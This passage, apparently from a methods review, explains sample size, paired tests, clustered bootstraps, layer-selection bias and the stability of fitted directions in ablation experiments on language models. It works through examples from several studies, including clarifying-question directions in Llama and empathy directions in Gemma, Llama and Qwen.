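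Kotawala (2026) points out in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* that several common power calculators are built for two separate groups. Users who try to adjust for pairing by multiplying the output by one minus the correlation between the runs get about half the number of prompts they need. In the running example, the correlation is 0.58, and this shortcut gives 75 prompts instead of 150.

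Kotawala also finds that, across 40 comparisons of language models, unpaired tests need a median of 2.15 times as many questions as paired ones. The paper wrongly attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, whose sample-size formula is already paired because it subtracts the covariance between the two sets of scores.

Failing to find an effect doesn't show that there is none, so a researcher who wants to claim that a direction is *not* needed can use an equivalence test. This checks whether the delta is reliably smaller than some margin, such as 5 points either way. The 90 per cent confidence interval has to fit inside the margin. With a 5-point margin and a true delta of zero, 80 per cent power requires about 690 prompts if 20 per cent of them change at random, and about 170 if only 5 per cent do. Lin ran equivalence tests on the 900 video questions and could exclude gains of 5 points or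 more, but not gains of a few points.

### Small samples exaggerate the effects they find

At n = 20, a delta passes the test only if it is larger than 1.96 × 9.7 = 19 points. A subsample that measured the true 10-point drop exactly would fail, and any subsample that passes has, by chance, overestimated the drop by at least a factor of about two.

| Prompts | Standard error (points) | Subsamples with no drop or a rise | Smallest drop that passes | Chance of passing | Average drop among those that pass |
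|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.7 | 22% | 19 | 18% | 24 |
| 50 | 6.2 | 7% | 12 | 37% | 16 |
| 150 | 3.6 | 0.3% | 7 | 80% | 11 |
| 200 | 3.1 | under 0.1% | 6 | 90% | 11 |

The true drop is 10 points in every row, and the last three columns use the normal approximation. If researchers test ablations on 20 prompts and publish only significant results, the published drops will average about 24 points, and most larger replications will find smaller drops. The exaggeration nearly disappears once power reaches 80 per cent.

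The 82 per cent of 20-prompt experiments that fail the test are just as misleading if someone takes them as evidence that the model doesn't need the direction.

Lin saw this kind of shrinkage in three of four comparisons, which were up to 3.8 times as large on the 200 questions used during development as on the full 900 (6.5 points against 1.7). One comparison had the opposite sign. Lin had written part of the system after inspecting those 200 questions, so some of the inflation may come from tuning rather than chance.

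A p-value just under 0.05 is weak evidence about the size of an effect for the same reason. Kotawala divides the number of examples in a study by the number needed for 80 per cent power at the observed effect. For a result at 1.96 standard errors, this ratio is (1.96/2.80)², or about one half. Kotawala's example is a gap of 0.46 points between two models on 10,042 questions. The large-sample form of McNemar's test gives p = 0.049 and the exact form gives 0.054, and the benchmark has about half the questions needed for 80 per cent power at that gap. Kotawala warns against converting the ratio into an estimate of the study's power to decide whether the effect is real. The observed effect is noisy, and if it has just passed a significance test, it is probably too large.

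### McNemar's test

For yes/no outcomes, the standard paired test uses only the prompts whose outcome changed. If the ablation has no systematic effect, each of these prompts is equally likely to be a loss or a gain. With 15 losses and 5 gains, the p-value is twice the chance of getting 5 or fewer heads in 20 fair coin tosses, or 0.041.

The same delta can be strong or weak evidence. All of these results come from 100 prompts and have a delta of −10 points:

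| Lost the behaviour | Gained it | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.002 |
| 15 | 5 | 0.041 |
| 30 | 20 | 0.20 |

The exact test also needs at least six changes in one direction to reach significance at the 0.05 level. Five losses and no gains give p = 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, while six losses give 0.031. On 20 prompts, six losses are a drop of 30 points. If the true drop is 10 points, with 15 per cent of prompts lost and 5 per cent gained, the exact test detects it about 3 per cent of the time, and the significant drops average 33 points. The test loses little power with larger samples. In Kotawala's simulations with 500 prompts, it had about 3 points less power than the large-sample version.

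In *Consistency Is Not Correction*, Sethi (2026) studied controllers that replace a language model's answer when some measure of confidence is low. Sethi points out that a controller that leaves correct answers alone can only change the outcome where the original answer was wrong, so the number of wrong answers caps the number of discordant pairs. In one test, the controller could reach only four errors, but significance required at least six discordant pairs, so even correcting all four would not have given a significant result.

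Ablation has the same cap, since it can only remove a behaviour from prompts that showed it. If the intact model shows the behaviour in 5 of 50 prompts, even removing it from all 5 gives p = 0.0625. One fix is to test only on prompts where the behaviour occurs. If the answers are sampled at random, some of those prompts showed the behaviour by chance and would not show it again even without the ablation, so the baseline has to come from a fresh run of the intact model.

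Repeating the intact run is worth doing anyway, because it shows how many prompts get a different answer without any ablation. All of the improvement from Sethi's six controllers on a set of arithmetic problems came from one problem. On that problem, the model had given different answers to identical requests even at temperature zero, which is supposed to make answers repeatable.

### Clarifying questions in Llama

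The all-layer experiment on clarifying questions in Llama-3.3-70B is a good case for these tests because Jalal-Kamali also reports the discordant counts. The direction used for each half of the requests was fitted on the other half.

| Half | Direction removed | Clarifying questions, of 50 | Lost | Gained | Exact p-value | Delta in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Fitted | 21 → 9 | 14 | 2 | 0.004 | −24 (−38 to −10) |
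| First | Random | 21 → 19 | 3 | 1 | 0.63 | −4 (−12 to +4) |
| Second | Fitted | 23 → 5 | 18 | 0 | 0.000008 | −36 (−49 to −23) |
| Second | Random | 23 → 23 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

For the fitted direction in the first half, b = 14/50 = 0.28 and c = 2/50 = 0.04. The variance is 0.32 − 0.24² = 0.262, so the standard error is √(0.262/50), or 7.2 points. The p-value from McNemar's test is twice the chance of getting 2 or fewer heads in 16 fair coin tosses, which is 2 × (1 + 16 + 120)/65,536 = 0.004. In the second half, the p-value is 2/2¹⁸, or about 0.000008.

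Fifty prompts were enough to detect the effect here because it is large and nearly all the changes go in the same direction. The estimate of its size is still imprecise, with an interval of 10 to 38 points for the first half.

Jalal-Kamali says the second half reproduced the effect more strongly, but there is little reason to think the second direction worked better. The two deltas differ by 12 points with a standard error of 9.9, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 23 per cent of the time.

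The fitted and random directions also need a direct comparison on the same prompts. In the second half, the random ablation changed no labels, so the counts are again 18 to 0. In the first half, the two ablated runs ended at 9 and 19, and they can disagree on at most 16 + 4 = 20 requests. In the worst case they split 15 to 5, which gives p = 0.04, and more overlap between the changed requests would lower p. The fitted direction had a larger effect than this random direction in both halves.

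The random runs also give a rough noise level. Removing a random direction altered the wording of 42 of 50 answers in the first half and 44 in the second, but changed only four labels in total.

Jalal-Kamali calculated beforehand what his sample sizes could detect in the wider study. That study made 330 comparisons between models, so it needed a stricter threshold than 0.05. At p < 0.001, the exact test requires at least 11 changes in one direction. If one model shows a behaviour 30 per cent of the time and another never does, the chance of reaching 11 changes is 1.7 per cent with 20 prompts, 92 per cent with 50 and over 99.99 per cent with 100.

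### When several episodes share a question

The formulas so far assume that each prompt is an independent draw, but many experiments reuse their questions. In the capitulation experiment, for example, each model faced four forms of objection to the same fact. If a model is easily talked out of a fact, all four episodes may change together, and so carry less information than four separate questions would.

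Take 50 questions with four episodes each. If the differences within a question have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the delta grows by the design effect

1 + (episodes per question − 1) × correlation = 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5

The 200 episodes then give as much information as 80 independent ones, so the standard error in the running example is 4.9 points instead of 3.1. McNemar's test has the same problem because it treats discordant episodes as independent.

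The clustered bootstrap handles this by resampling whole questions:

```
repeat 10,000 times:
    draw 50 questions from the 50, with replacement
    keep every episode of each drawn question, from both runs
    record the ablated rate minus the intact rate
95% interval = the middle 95% of the recorded deltas
```

"With replacement" means that a question can turn up twice in one round and not at all in another. The spread of the recorded deltas approximates the spread that new questions would produce. Resampling single episodes would break up the groups and make the interval too narrow. Resampling the two runs separately would discard the correlation between them and make the interval too wide.

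Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple designs, because a formula does the same job:

SE = (1/n) × √[Σ over questions of (Σ over its episodes of (D − average D))²]

The inner sum gives more weight to losses that fall on the same question. If the average is near zero, four losses on four different questions add 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 under the root, while four losses on one question add 4² = 16. In Miller's data, accounting for groups made the standard error 3.05 times larger on one reading-comprehension test, which has many questions about each passage. In a summary of the paper, Anthropic advises clustering on whatever the researchers drew at random, which for this test is the passage.

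When groups are large, even a weak correlation within them can greatly increase the number of examples needed. Kotawala compared two models that were 6.6 points apart on a benchmark of 12,032 questions. If the questions were independent, 432 would have been enough to detect the gap. Accounting for a correlation of only 0.036 within each of the benchmark's 14 subjects raised that number to 13,621. The correlation is uncertain because there are so few groups, but Kotawala's checks suggest that it was real.

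Groups aren't always labelled. Sethi found that 30 supposedly separate tasks included only 26 distinct ones, and merged the duplicates before resampling.

Sampling several answers to each prompt also creates groups. Ten answers to each of 20 prompts are not 200 independent results, but averaging them within each prompt removes some noise. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Sampling more than ten helps little, because the remaining variation is between questions. If the behaviour shows in the first token, using the model's probability for that token removes the sampling noise without generating any answers. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove this noise. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across prompts, always taking the more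 likely answer rounds each one to 0 or 1, which triples the variance between prompts.

### Interactions need more data

The interaction between two layers compares four runs. Write y for a prompt's outcome, 1 if it shows the behaviour and 0 if not, with subscripts for the layers ablated. The joint loss minus the two separate losses is

(y₀ − y₁₂) − (y₀ − y₁) − (y₀ − y₂) = y₁ + y₂ − y₀ − y₁₂

An interaction is the difference between two deltas, so it combines four noisy outcomes, twice as many as a single delta. If all four have the same variance and every pair of runs is equally correlated, the interaction also has twice the variance. Detecting a 10-point interaction would then take about 300 prompts, compared with 150 for a delta of the same size. Interactions are often smaller than the effects they are built from, and detecting a 5-point interaction would take about 1,200 prompts.

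For a band of k layers the problem gets much worse. The intact run now enters the sum k − 1 times, so any luck in it is multiplied. Under the same assumptions, the variance relative to a single delta is

[(k − 1)² + k + 1] / 2

The variance of an interaction is 2 times that of a single delta for two layers, 11 times for five and 37 times for nine. Detecting a 10-point interaction over nine layers would take more than 5,000 prompts. The interaction of −15 points worked out earlier from Nakamura's five refusal directions has the same form, so its standard error is roughly 3.3 times that of one of the deltas used to calculate it. On 100 prompts, the interaction's standard error could easily be 10 points.

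So estimating a whole-band interaction is a poor use of a small prompt set. Comparing ablation of the full band with ablation of all but one of its layers needs only an ordinary paired delta.

### The empathy study

Jisun (2026), in *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, ran into most of these problems while testing whether three chat models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9b and Qwen2.5-7B) need a direction for empathy. Jisun used replies to people in distress, each rated from 0 to 2 on Recognition (showing that one understands what the person is going through) and Resonance (responding with warmth). For each quality and model, Jisun fitted a difference-of-means direction on 100 high-rated and 100 low-rated exchanges. A third direction came from the models' own replies.

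The necessity test projected one direction out at every layer and token position while the model replied. GPT-4o scored each reply from 1 to 7 for understanding, without seeing which condition it came from. For each prompt, Jisun compared this score with the average under five random-direction ablations. The table shows the difference on 15 prompts.

| Model | Recognition removed | Resonance removed | Direction from replies removed |
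|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.00 | −0.07 | 0.00 |
| Gemma | −0.53 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| Qwen | −0.03 | −0.16 | −0.03 |

Jisun retested the one large result on 50 prompts and got a delta of −0.40, with a 95 per cent interval of −0.51 to −0.30. Jisun randomly flipped the signs of the per-prompt differences 10,000 times, which gave a p-value of 0.0001, the smallest possible with that many flips.

The drop of 0.13 between the estimate on 15 prompts and the one on 50 is within sampling error. The differences had a standard deviation of about 0.39 across prompts, so the standard error is 0.39/√15 = 0.10 on 15 prompts and 0.39/√50 = 0.055 on 50. If the two sets of prompts were separate, the standard error of the drop is √(0.10² + 0.055²) = 0.115, and the drop is 1.1 standard errors. If the 15 were part of the 50, the standard error is 0.39 × √(1/15 − 1/50) = 0.084, and the drop is 1.5 standard errors.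 Some shrinkage was also likely because Jisun repeated the largest of nine deltas.

The effect of the Resonance direction in Llama on the judge's scores fell further, from +1.38 with 8 prompts to +0.62 with 50, where the interval of −0.04 to +1.26 includes zero. That interval implies a standard error of about 0.8 points at 8 prompts, so a fall of 0.76 is unremarkable too. Jisun rightly reports the result from the largest sample in each case.

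The minimum detectable effect on 50 prompts is 2.80/√50 = 0.40 standard deviations, or about 0.16 points. The Gemma drop is well above that but well below one point, Jisun's threshold for a difference that matters in practice. More prompts would narrow the interval but would not make the effect larger.

Jisun says that 15 prompts were enough to detect only effects of about one point or more in the six Llama and Qwen comparisons, and claims only that there was no large effect. With Gemma's spread of 0.39, the limit would be about 0.3 points, so a one-point limit makes sense only if scores in Llama and Qwen varied about three times as much from prompt to prompt. If they did, a drop as large as Gemma's could have gone unnoticed in both models.

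### Shorter replies

Removing the Recognition direction also cut Gemma's replies from about 100 words to 66, and the judge gave longer replies higher scores. Jisun therefore fitted a regression that predicts each score from whether the direction was removed, how long the reply was and which prompt it answered. The table gives the estimated effect of the removal.

| Adjusted for | Judge, understanding (1–7) | Judge, warmth (1–7) | Classifier, understanding (0–2) |
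|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | −0.40 | −0.24 | −0.20 |
| length | −0.17 | −0.07 | −0.29 |
| length and prompt | −0.13 | 0.00 | −0.19 |

The judge's scores rose by 0.0067 points per word, so the 34 missing words account for about 0.23 of the 0.40-point drop. After the full adjustment, the drop is no longer significant. But its interval, −0.35 to +0.08, is about twice as wide as before and still includes a drop nearly as large as the original. The judge may have been responding only to length, but we can't tell from these data.

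The classifier is a small model trained on the human ratings. It reads only the first 64 tokens of a reply, so later text in a long reply can't raise its score. The drop in its score barely changed after the full adjustment, at −0.19 with an interval of −0.35 to −0.03. A simpler check, which first averaged the scores of the random-ablation replies for each prompt, gave −0.22 with p = 0.06. Jisun bases the necessity claim on the classifier.

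Adjusting for length estimates only the part of the effect that doesn't come from the change in length, because the ablation caused the shortening. If Gemma's replies convey understanding partly by using more words to describe the person's situation, the adjustment subtracts some of the effect under study. The adjusted figure is also partly an extrapolation, since the ablation almost always shortened the reply and left few pairs of equal length to compare.

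### When the scorer is too coarse

A larger sample averages out random error in the scores, but it doesn't help if the scorer can't detect the change. For example, an ablation can halve the log-odds of refusal on every prompt without changing the number of refusals under greedy decoding. The delta in that count is then zero whether the test uses 15 prompts or 15,000.

Partial insensitivity is more common. If a scorer catches a share s of the answers that show a behaviour and wrongly flags a share f of those that don't, then

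measured delta = (s − f) × true delta

With s = 0.8 and f = 0.2, a 10-point drop is measured as 6 points, and detecting it takes at least 2.8 times as many prompts as with an error-free scorer. The required number of prompts grows without limit as s and f get closer together. The formula also assumes that the scorer makes the same errors in both runs. A judge that rewards length breaks that assumption when the ablation shortens the answers, and the measured score can then drop even if the model's true performance hasn't.

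Jisun met this problem when *adding* the Recognition direction, which left the understanding scores flat in all three models. The classifier had never chosen the middle rating for understanding on 617 held-out examples, so it almost always chooses between 0 and 2. Its score is an average of the ratings weighted by its confidence in each, so the score can fall between 0 and 2, but small changes may barely shift it. The classifier did separate replies to emotional prompts from replies to neutral ones in Llama and Gemma, but not in Qwen. Ablation lowered Gemma's score by 0.20, about the same as its gap between emotional and neutral prompts (0.21), so Jisun trusts the classifier for Gemma's ablation result but not for the flat results.

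To test for finer differences, Jisun wrote 16 pairs of replies that were equally warm but differed in how specifically they named the person's experience. The classifier scored the more specific reply higher in 11 pairs. The average difference was 0.12 (0.38 standard deviations, p = 0.16). Jisun calls the effect of adding the direction "unmeasurable" rather than absent.

That reading of the flat scores is right, but the control has its own sample-size problem. With 16 pairs, the minimum detectable effect is 2.80/√16 = 0.70 standard deviations. If the classifier separates such pairs by 0.38 standard deviations, detecting that effect would take about 54 pairs. The control therefore leaves open whether the classifier can detect these differences, and the 617 examples are better evidence that it detects them poorly.

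Human readers did no better. Six volunteers compared pairs of replies written to differ clearly in warmth or understanding. They picked the intended reply in 23 of 42 judgements for warmth and 21 of 47 for understanding, about what guessing would give. They also showed no consistent preference between Qwen's replies with and without the Resonance direction added, but Jisun draws no conclusion from that either, because the panel couldn't reliably order the pairs with known differences.

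## How do the choice of layer and the fitting sample distort the delta?

The standard errors so far apply only if the researcher fixed the layer and the direction before measuring the delta. Researchers often ablate at every layer, using a direction they fitted on a limited number of prompts, and report the layer with the largest effect. Picking the largest effect tends to exaggerate the delta, and a poorly fitted direction tends to shrink it. A standard error calculated over test prompts doesn't account for either problem.

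### The largest of 32 deltas

Suppose removing a direction has no effect at any of a model's 32 layers, and each layer's delta has a standard error of 6 points, about what 50 prompts give in the running example. If the 32 errors are independent, the largest drop averages 2.07 standard errors, or about 12 points. The chance that at least one layer shows a significant drop is 1 − 0.975³², or about 56 per cent.

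A sweep this noisy is also bad at finding a real effect. If one layer has a true drop of 10 points and the other 31 have none, that layer shows the largest drop only 37 per cent of the time.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found regions of a dead salmon's brain that seemed to respond to photographs of people. The analysis tested many regions without correcting for their number. The paper reports a similar result for a BERT model with random weights, in which some combinations of layer and activation pattern correlate "significantly" with the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences.

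The expected maximum also grows with the number of layers. With the same standard error and no true effect, the largest drop would average 10 points in a 12-layer model and 15 in an 80-layer model, so peaks from models with different numbers of layers are not directly comparable. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026) discusses this problem for scores that compare models' activations with brain recordings. Each model was scored at its best layer, and larger models had more layers to choose from, so selection alone could have made them look more brain-like. The researchers checked for this by choosing each model's layer using some people's recordings and scoring it on other people's.

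### Correlated layers

The deltas in a sweep are correlated because they all use the same prompts and the same intact run. If all the runs have equal variance and every pair of runs is equally correlated, any two deltas have a correlation of 0.5. The shared half of the error variance shifts every delta equally, so only the other half contributes to the average size of the largest drop, which is then 12.4 × √0.5 = 8.8 points.

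The deltas of neighbouring layers are probably more correlated than that, since each layer only adds to the residual stream it receives. If every pair of deltas had a correlation of 0.9, the largest drop would average 3.9 points.

However, agreement between neighbouring layers is weaker evidence when the layers are correlated. In *One Mistake, Three Layers*, Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026) tested rules for deciding where in a network a signal first becomes readable. They simulated 65 stages with a correlation of 0.9 between neighbours and added a weak signal from stage 20 onwards. A rule that required three consecutive stages above a noise threshold placed the start of the signal at stage 1, while a rule that required five correctly placed it at stage 20.

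They then applied both rules to a model of protein structure, using shuffled labels so there was no real signal. They still detected a signal 12 to 17 per cent of the time with the three-stage rule, compared with 4 to 7 per cent with the five-stage rule. Similarly, large ablation drops at three neighbouring layers could all come from the same chance effect.

### Choosing on one split and measuring on another

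The simplest remedy is to choose the layer on one half of the prompts and measure the delta on the other half. Chance variation that made a layer look best on the first half doesn't carry over to the second, so the second measurement has no upward bias. The direction must also be fitted on prompts outside the measuring half. Halving the test set makes the standard error about 1.4 times as large, but the halves can swap roles so that every prompt contributes to a measurement.

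Choosing the layer on the test data can inflate the peak score substantially. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) measured this bias for probes on models of brain recordings, in 36 combinations of model and benchmark. Choosing the layer on separate validation data lowered the peak score by 0.034 on average and by up to 0.191. In nine of the 36 combinations, a middle layer that had seemed better than the output turned out to be worse.

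In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) searched 1,024 attention heads in Mistral-7B for the one whose arrangement of demographic groups best matched the groups' answers in opinion surveys. The best head's correlation with the survey data fell on held-out data, from 0.74 to about 0.6 for groups defined by age and political party, and from 0.45 to between 0.21 and 0.32 for groups defined by race and religion.

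A formula for the expected exaggeration can be unreliable when test sets are small. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) compared a prediction based on the normal distribution with the inflation it observed when software picked the best of several candidate prompts. The predictions for four settings were 9.0, 0.9, 7.7 and 1.9 points, and the observed values were 5.5, 0.7, 6.6 and 2.4. With only 16 validation items, six to nine candidates tied for the best score, which the normal model doesn't allow for. Ties are also likely in a layer sweep on 20 prompts, where a delta can change only in steps of 5 points.

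### Correcting for the maximum

The alternative is to keep all the prompts for the sweep and set a stricter threshold. Dividing the 5 per cent significance level by 32 raises the threshold from 1.96 standard errors to 3.16, or from 12 points to 19 in this example. This is stricter than necessary when layers are correlated.

A permutation test can take the correlation into account. Robbani ran one on a sweep that replaced the output of all the attention heads at one layer with their output for a different demographic group. For each of six types of group, the data came from 12 pairs of groups, with 20 questions per pair. The test works like this:

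```
for each of the 2^12 = 4,096 ways to assign + or − to the pairs:
    multiply each pair's effects, at all 32 layers, by its sign
    compute the average effect at each layer
    record the largest
p = share of recorded values at least as large as the observed maximum
```

Each pair keeps the same sign at every layer, which preserves the correlation between layers. The clearest effect had p = 0.002, so about 8 of the 4,096 sign patterns produced a maximum at least as large. No layer passed for the type of group that the model represented most faithfully.

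*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) uses a stricter version for probes, shuffling the labels and repeating the whole search, including the fitting and the scan over layers. The best of 29 layers fitted to the real labels is then compared with the best of 29 fitted to shuffled labels. Doing the same for an ablation would take a lot of compute, because every shuffle would require a new sweep.

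These corrections adjust the p-value but not the size of the effect. A drop that passes the 19-point threshold is still likely to be exaggerated, and an unbiased estimate requires new prompts.

### The most readable layer and the most fragile one

Another way to avoid picking the largest delta is to choose the layer by probe accuracy, which is roughly how Jalal-Kamali chose layer 40. But a layer sweep by Jiang shows that the layer with the highest probe accuracy can be a poor choice for detecting an ablation effect.

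The sweep covers the 24-layer Mamba model described earlier and two Pythia models, which Jiang also fine-tuned on the bracket task. The drops below are percentages of the accuracy above chance, with standard deviations over four training runs. Layers are numbered from 0.

| Model | Layer with the best probe | Drop at that layer | Layer with the largest drop | Drop at that layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
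| Pythia-160M (12 layers) | 11 | 18.6 ± 3.9 | 7 | 30.2 ± 19.0 |
| Pythia-410M (24 layers) | 22 | 3.8 ± 4.5 | 9 | 21.2 ± 23.0 |
| Mamba-130M (24 layers) | 23 | 0.67 ± 0.64 | 19 | 46.3 ± 19.9 |

The largest drops were 41 to 141 times those from removing random directions at the same layers, so general damage doesn't explain them. The small drop at Mamba's last layer doesn't mean the layer lacks the answer. In a separate test, Jiang copied the activation at a single position after layer 22 from one sequence's run into another's, which restored 98 per cent of the gap in the first sequence's correct-answer score. That one activation therefore nearly determined the answer.

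Jiang concludes that the two peaks fall at different layers in every pretrained model tested. The evidence is good for Mamba, where the drops at the two layers differ by about 46 points. In Pythia-160M, they differ by only 11.6 points, with a standard error between 7.6 and 11.4 points, depending on how the two drops vary together across runs. With four runs, a difference has to exceed 3.18 standard errors to be significant, and this one is at most about 1.5. It may also be inflated, because layer 7 was picked for having the largest drop of 12 layers. Pythia-410M's difference isn't significant either.

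In Pythia-160M, the two peaks coincide at layer 11 on Parity and S3, although the drops there are only 3.6 and 1.7 per cent. The gap between the readability and fragility peaks therefore depends on the task as well as the model.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found a similar mismatch between two other measurements. They studied 652 facts that GPT-J knew, such as which city a building is in. To locate a fact, they added noise to the subject's name, restored the original MLP outputs a few layers at a time, and checked which layers brought back the right answer. They then edited one layer's weights to make the model give a new answer.

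Some layers were easier to edit than others, whatever the fact, and the choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in editing success. The restoration effect explained only 1.6 per cent, though the layers that restored a fact best should also have been the best ones to edit if facts should be edited where they are stored.

The same may be true of ablation. A large drop at layer 19 could mean that the concept matters most there, or that later layers are sensitive to any disturbance in how layer 19 represents it. Choosing a layer by probe accuracy avoids inflating the delta, but it can select a layer where ablation has little effect. Choosing the layer by the delta itself, measured on separate prompts, avoids both problems.

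### Ties between perfect probes

Probe accuracy can also fail to identify a single best layer. On the bracket task, the probes in Jiang's small four-layer models reached 100 per cent accuracy at two to four consecutive layers, so the choice among them depended on tiny differences between training runs or on how the software broke ties.

Two of the four Mamba runs ablated the direction at layer 2, and the other two ablated it at layer 3. The relative drop was 0.12 to 0.14 at layer 2 and 0.000 at layer 3. If a paper reported only the average over the four runs, roughly 0.065 ± 0.075, readers would conclude that the models varied greatly from seed to seed, when the ablations had been done at different layers.

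Near-ties between layers matter less if the probe score is the result. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), the top three candidate layers differed by less than 0.015 on the main score, so any of them would have given nearly the same result. But in Jiang's models, layers with equal probe scores had very different deltas.

Jiang's solution is to use the shallowest layer whose probe comes within half a point of the best. Applying this rule consistently doesn't guarantee the same layer in every run. In the later subspace erasures on the bracket task, the layers used for the four Pythia-160M runs ranged from 6 to 10, so some of the variation between those runs may come from the choice of layer. Reporting the whole layer sweep for each run would separate the effect of layer choice from other differences between runs.

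### A direction fitted on few examples

Even at the right layer, a direction fitted on few examples points partly along noise. Let v be the direction that unlimited data would give, and suppose the fitted direction has a cosine of 0.8 with it:

fitted direction = 0.8v + 0.6n

Here n is a unit vector at right angles to v that came from the accidents of the sample. As in the earlier example with the same cosine, projecting out the fitted direction removes a component of length 8 from a concept's 10-unit contribution along v and leaves one of length 6. To see where the remainder lies, subtract 8 × (0.8v + 0.6n) = 6.4v + 4.8n from 10v:

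3.6v − 4.8n

The projection removes 64 per cent of the component along v. It also adds some of the concept along n, where there was none before.

If the behaviour varies in proportion to the component along v, a true drop of 10 points shrinks to 6.4. Detecting this smaller drop with 80 per cent power takes about 375 prompts instead of 150, if a fifth of the outcomes still change. More test prompts would make the 6.4-point estimate more precise, but recovering the missing 3.6 points requires a better direction, which usually means more fitting data.

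The noise part, n, could also add to the delta, because the projection removes part of any content the model represents along n.

### How stable are fitted directions?

Although v is unknown, fitting the direction separately on two halves of the data gives an estimate of the error. If the errors in the halves are independent and roughly at right angles to v and to each other, the cosine between the two fitted directions is c², where c is the cosine of each with v. The share of the component along v that remains after the projection is 1 − c², or one minus the cosine between the two fitted directions.

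Jalal-Kamali reports this figure for the clarifying-question direction in Llama, with 50 requests in each half:

| Method | Split-half cosine | Estimated cosine with v | Share along v left after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.82 | 0.91 | 18% |
| Ridge regression | 0.29 | 0.54 | 71% |

Ridge regression fits a linear predictor with a penalty on large weights. The last two columns are estimates from the formula. For ridge regression, v is the direction the method would give with unlimited data, which may differ from the v for the difference of means.

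Sampling error could therefore explain some of the clarifying questions that remained in Llama's output after the removal. Jalal-Kamali takes these questions to mean that the direction accounts for most of the behaviour but not all of it. However, a better estimate of the same direction might have removed more of them.

The two methods separated new requests about equally well, with average AUROCs of about 0.93. A direction can therefore predict well without being stable. With 8,192 dimensions and 50 examples, many different directions can separate the two groups.

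*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) found a more extreme case when fitting a direction for what users generally prefer. Directions fitted on two separate halves of 941 users had a cosine of only 0.37, yet their scores on new comparisons correlated at 0.92 and their accuracies were within 0.002 of each other. The two directions are nearly interchangeable for predicting preferences but not for ablation, because ablation removes the vector itself and these two vectors point in quite different directions.

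The number of examples needed for a stable direction depends on the behaviour. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, fitted difference-of-means directions for 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat and compared those from smaller samples with those from 500 pairs of prompts. For most behaviours, the cosine similarity exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. Directions for behaviours that were easier to steer needed fewer pairs to stabilise.

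These cosines are slightly too high because the smaller samples came from the same 500 pairs as the reference. Under the same noise model, a direction fitted on 100 pairs that has a cosine of 0.90 with the reference would have a cosine of about 0.87 with the direction fitted on unlimited data.

Braun also found that changing the format of the fitting prompts, such as by adding instructions or worked examples, produced clearly different directions that steered about equally well. Collecting more prompts in one format would not reveal this variation. A direction can also be stable and still track the wrong property. *Molecules Meet Language* (2026) refitted directions for chemical properties on 100 resamples of its data and found cosines close to 1 for nearly all of them, but warns that this doesn't rule out the influence of a confounding property.

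### When standardising misdirects the removal

Feature scaling can also cause a probe that predicts well to give a bad direction. After standardising, a coordinate that barely varies in the model can get as much weight as one that varies a lot. The conversion back to raw activations described earlier then divides each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation, which greatly enlarges the weights on coordinates that barely vary.

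Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, and the standardised probe gives them weights of 1 and 0.1, so it relies mostly on the first. Dividing the weights by the standard deviations correctly converts them to the original scale. The result is (0.1, 1), or about (0.10, 0.995) as a unit vector, which points almost entirely along the second coordinate. Projecting it out stops the old probe from working but leaves 99 per cent of the first coordinate, which carried most of the information.

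To detect probe directions with little variance, Jiang compared the variance along each one with the variance along random directions at the same layer. Most probe directions had tens of times as much. For the pretrained Mamba model on Parity, the ratio averaged only 1.0 and never exceeded 2.4. Removing that direction lowered relative accuracy by 0.02 per cent, but this doesn't show whether the model uses the information. Erasing a whole subspace from the same model eliminated most of its accuracy. Jiang doesn't interpret single-direction results when the ratio is below three. A difference-of-means direction avoids this problem if it is computed from the raw activations.

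### What a reported interval covers

Repeating an ablation experiment could mean using new test prompts, fitting the direction on new prompts, or training the model again from a different random seed. Each can change the delta, and a reported interval usually includes the variation from only some of them.

| What changes in the repeat | How to measure the variation | Claim that requires it |
|---|---|---|
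| Test prompts | A paired interval or bootstrap, with the direction fixed | Removing this vector changes this model's behaviour |
| Fitting prompts | Refit the direction on other prompts and ablate again | Directions found by this method have this effect in this model |
| Training seed | Retrain the model, refit and ablate again | Models trained in this way depend on such a direction |

The interval of 10 to 38 points for the first half of the clarifying-question experiment accounts only for variation in the test requests. Swapping the halves gave a second fitted direction and a drop of 36 points instead of 24, but two fits are too few to estimate how much the fitting sample matters, and the swap also changed the test requests.

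Jiang's ± 19.9 for Mamba is the standard deviation across four training runs, so the standard error of their average is half that, about 10 points. Each run had its own probe, so the standard deviation also includes some variation from fitting. More test sequences would hardly reduce the spread, because the runs differ.

Suppose a delta has a standard error of 3.1 points over 200 test prompts, and the true delta varies with a standard deviation of 5 points when the direction is refitted on new prompts. A claim about the fitting method then has a standard error of √(3.1² + 5²) = 5.9 points. If retraining the model adds a standard deviation of 20 points, a claim about models trained that way has a standard error of 21 points when it is based on a single training run.

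A bootstrap can account for uncertainty from the fitting sample if every round resamples the fitting prompts, refits the direction, repeats any choice of layer and reruns the ablation. Resampling only the test results takes much less compute, but it treats the direction and layer as fixed.

*Neural FOXP2* (2026) resamples both the data used to fit its directions and the prompts used to evaluate them, then combines the two results into one stability score. Reporting them separately would be more useful, because a combined score can hide an unstable direction when the measurement on the test prompts is precise. Researchers usually can't compare training seeds for large released models. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, is a single training run, so an experiment on it alone can't show whether a model from another run would depend on a similar direction.
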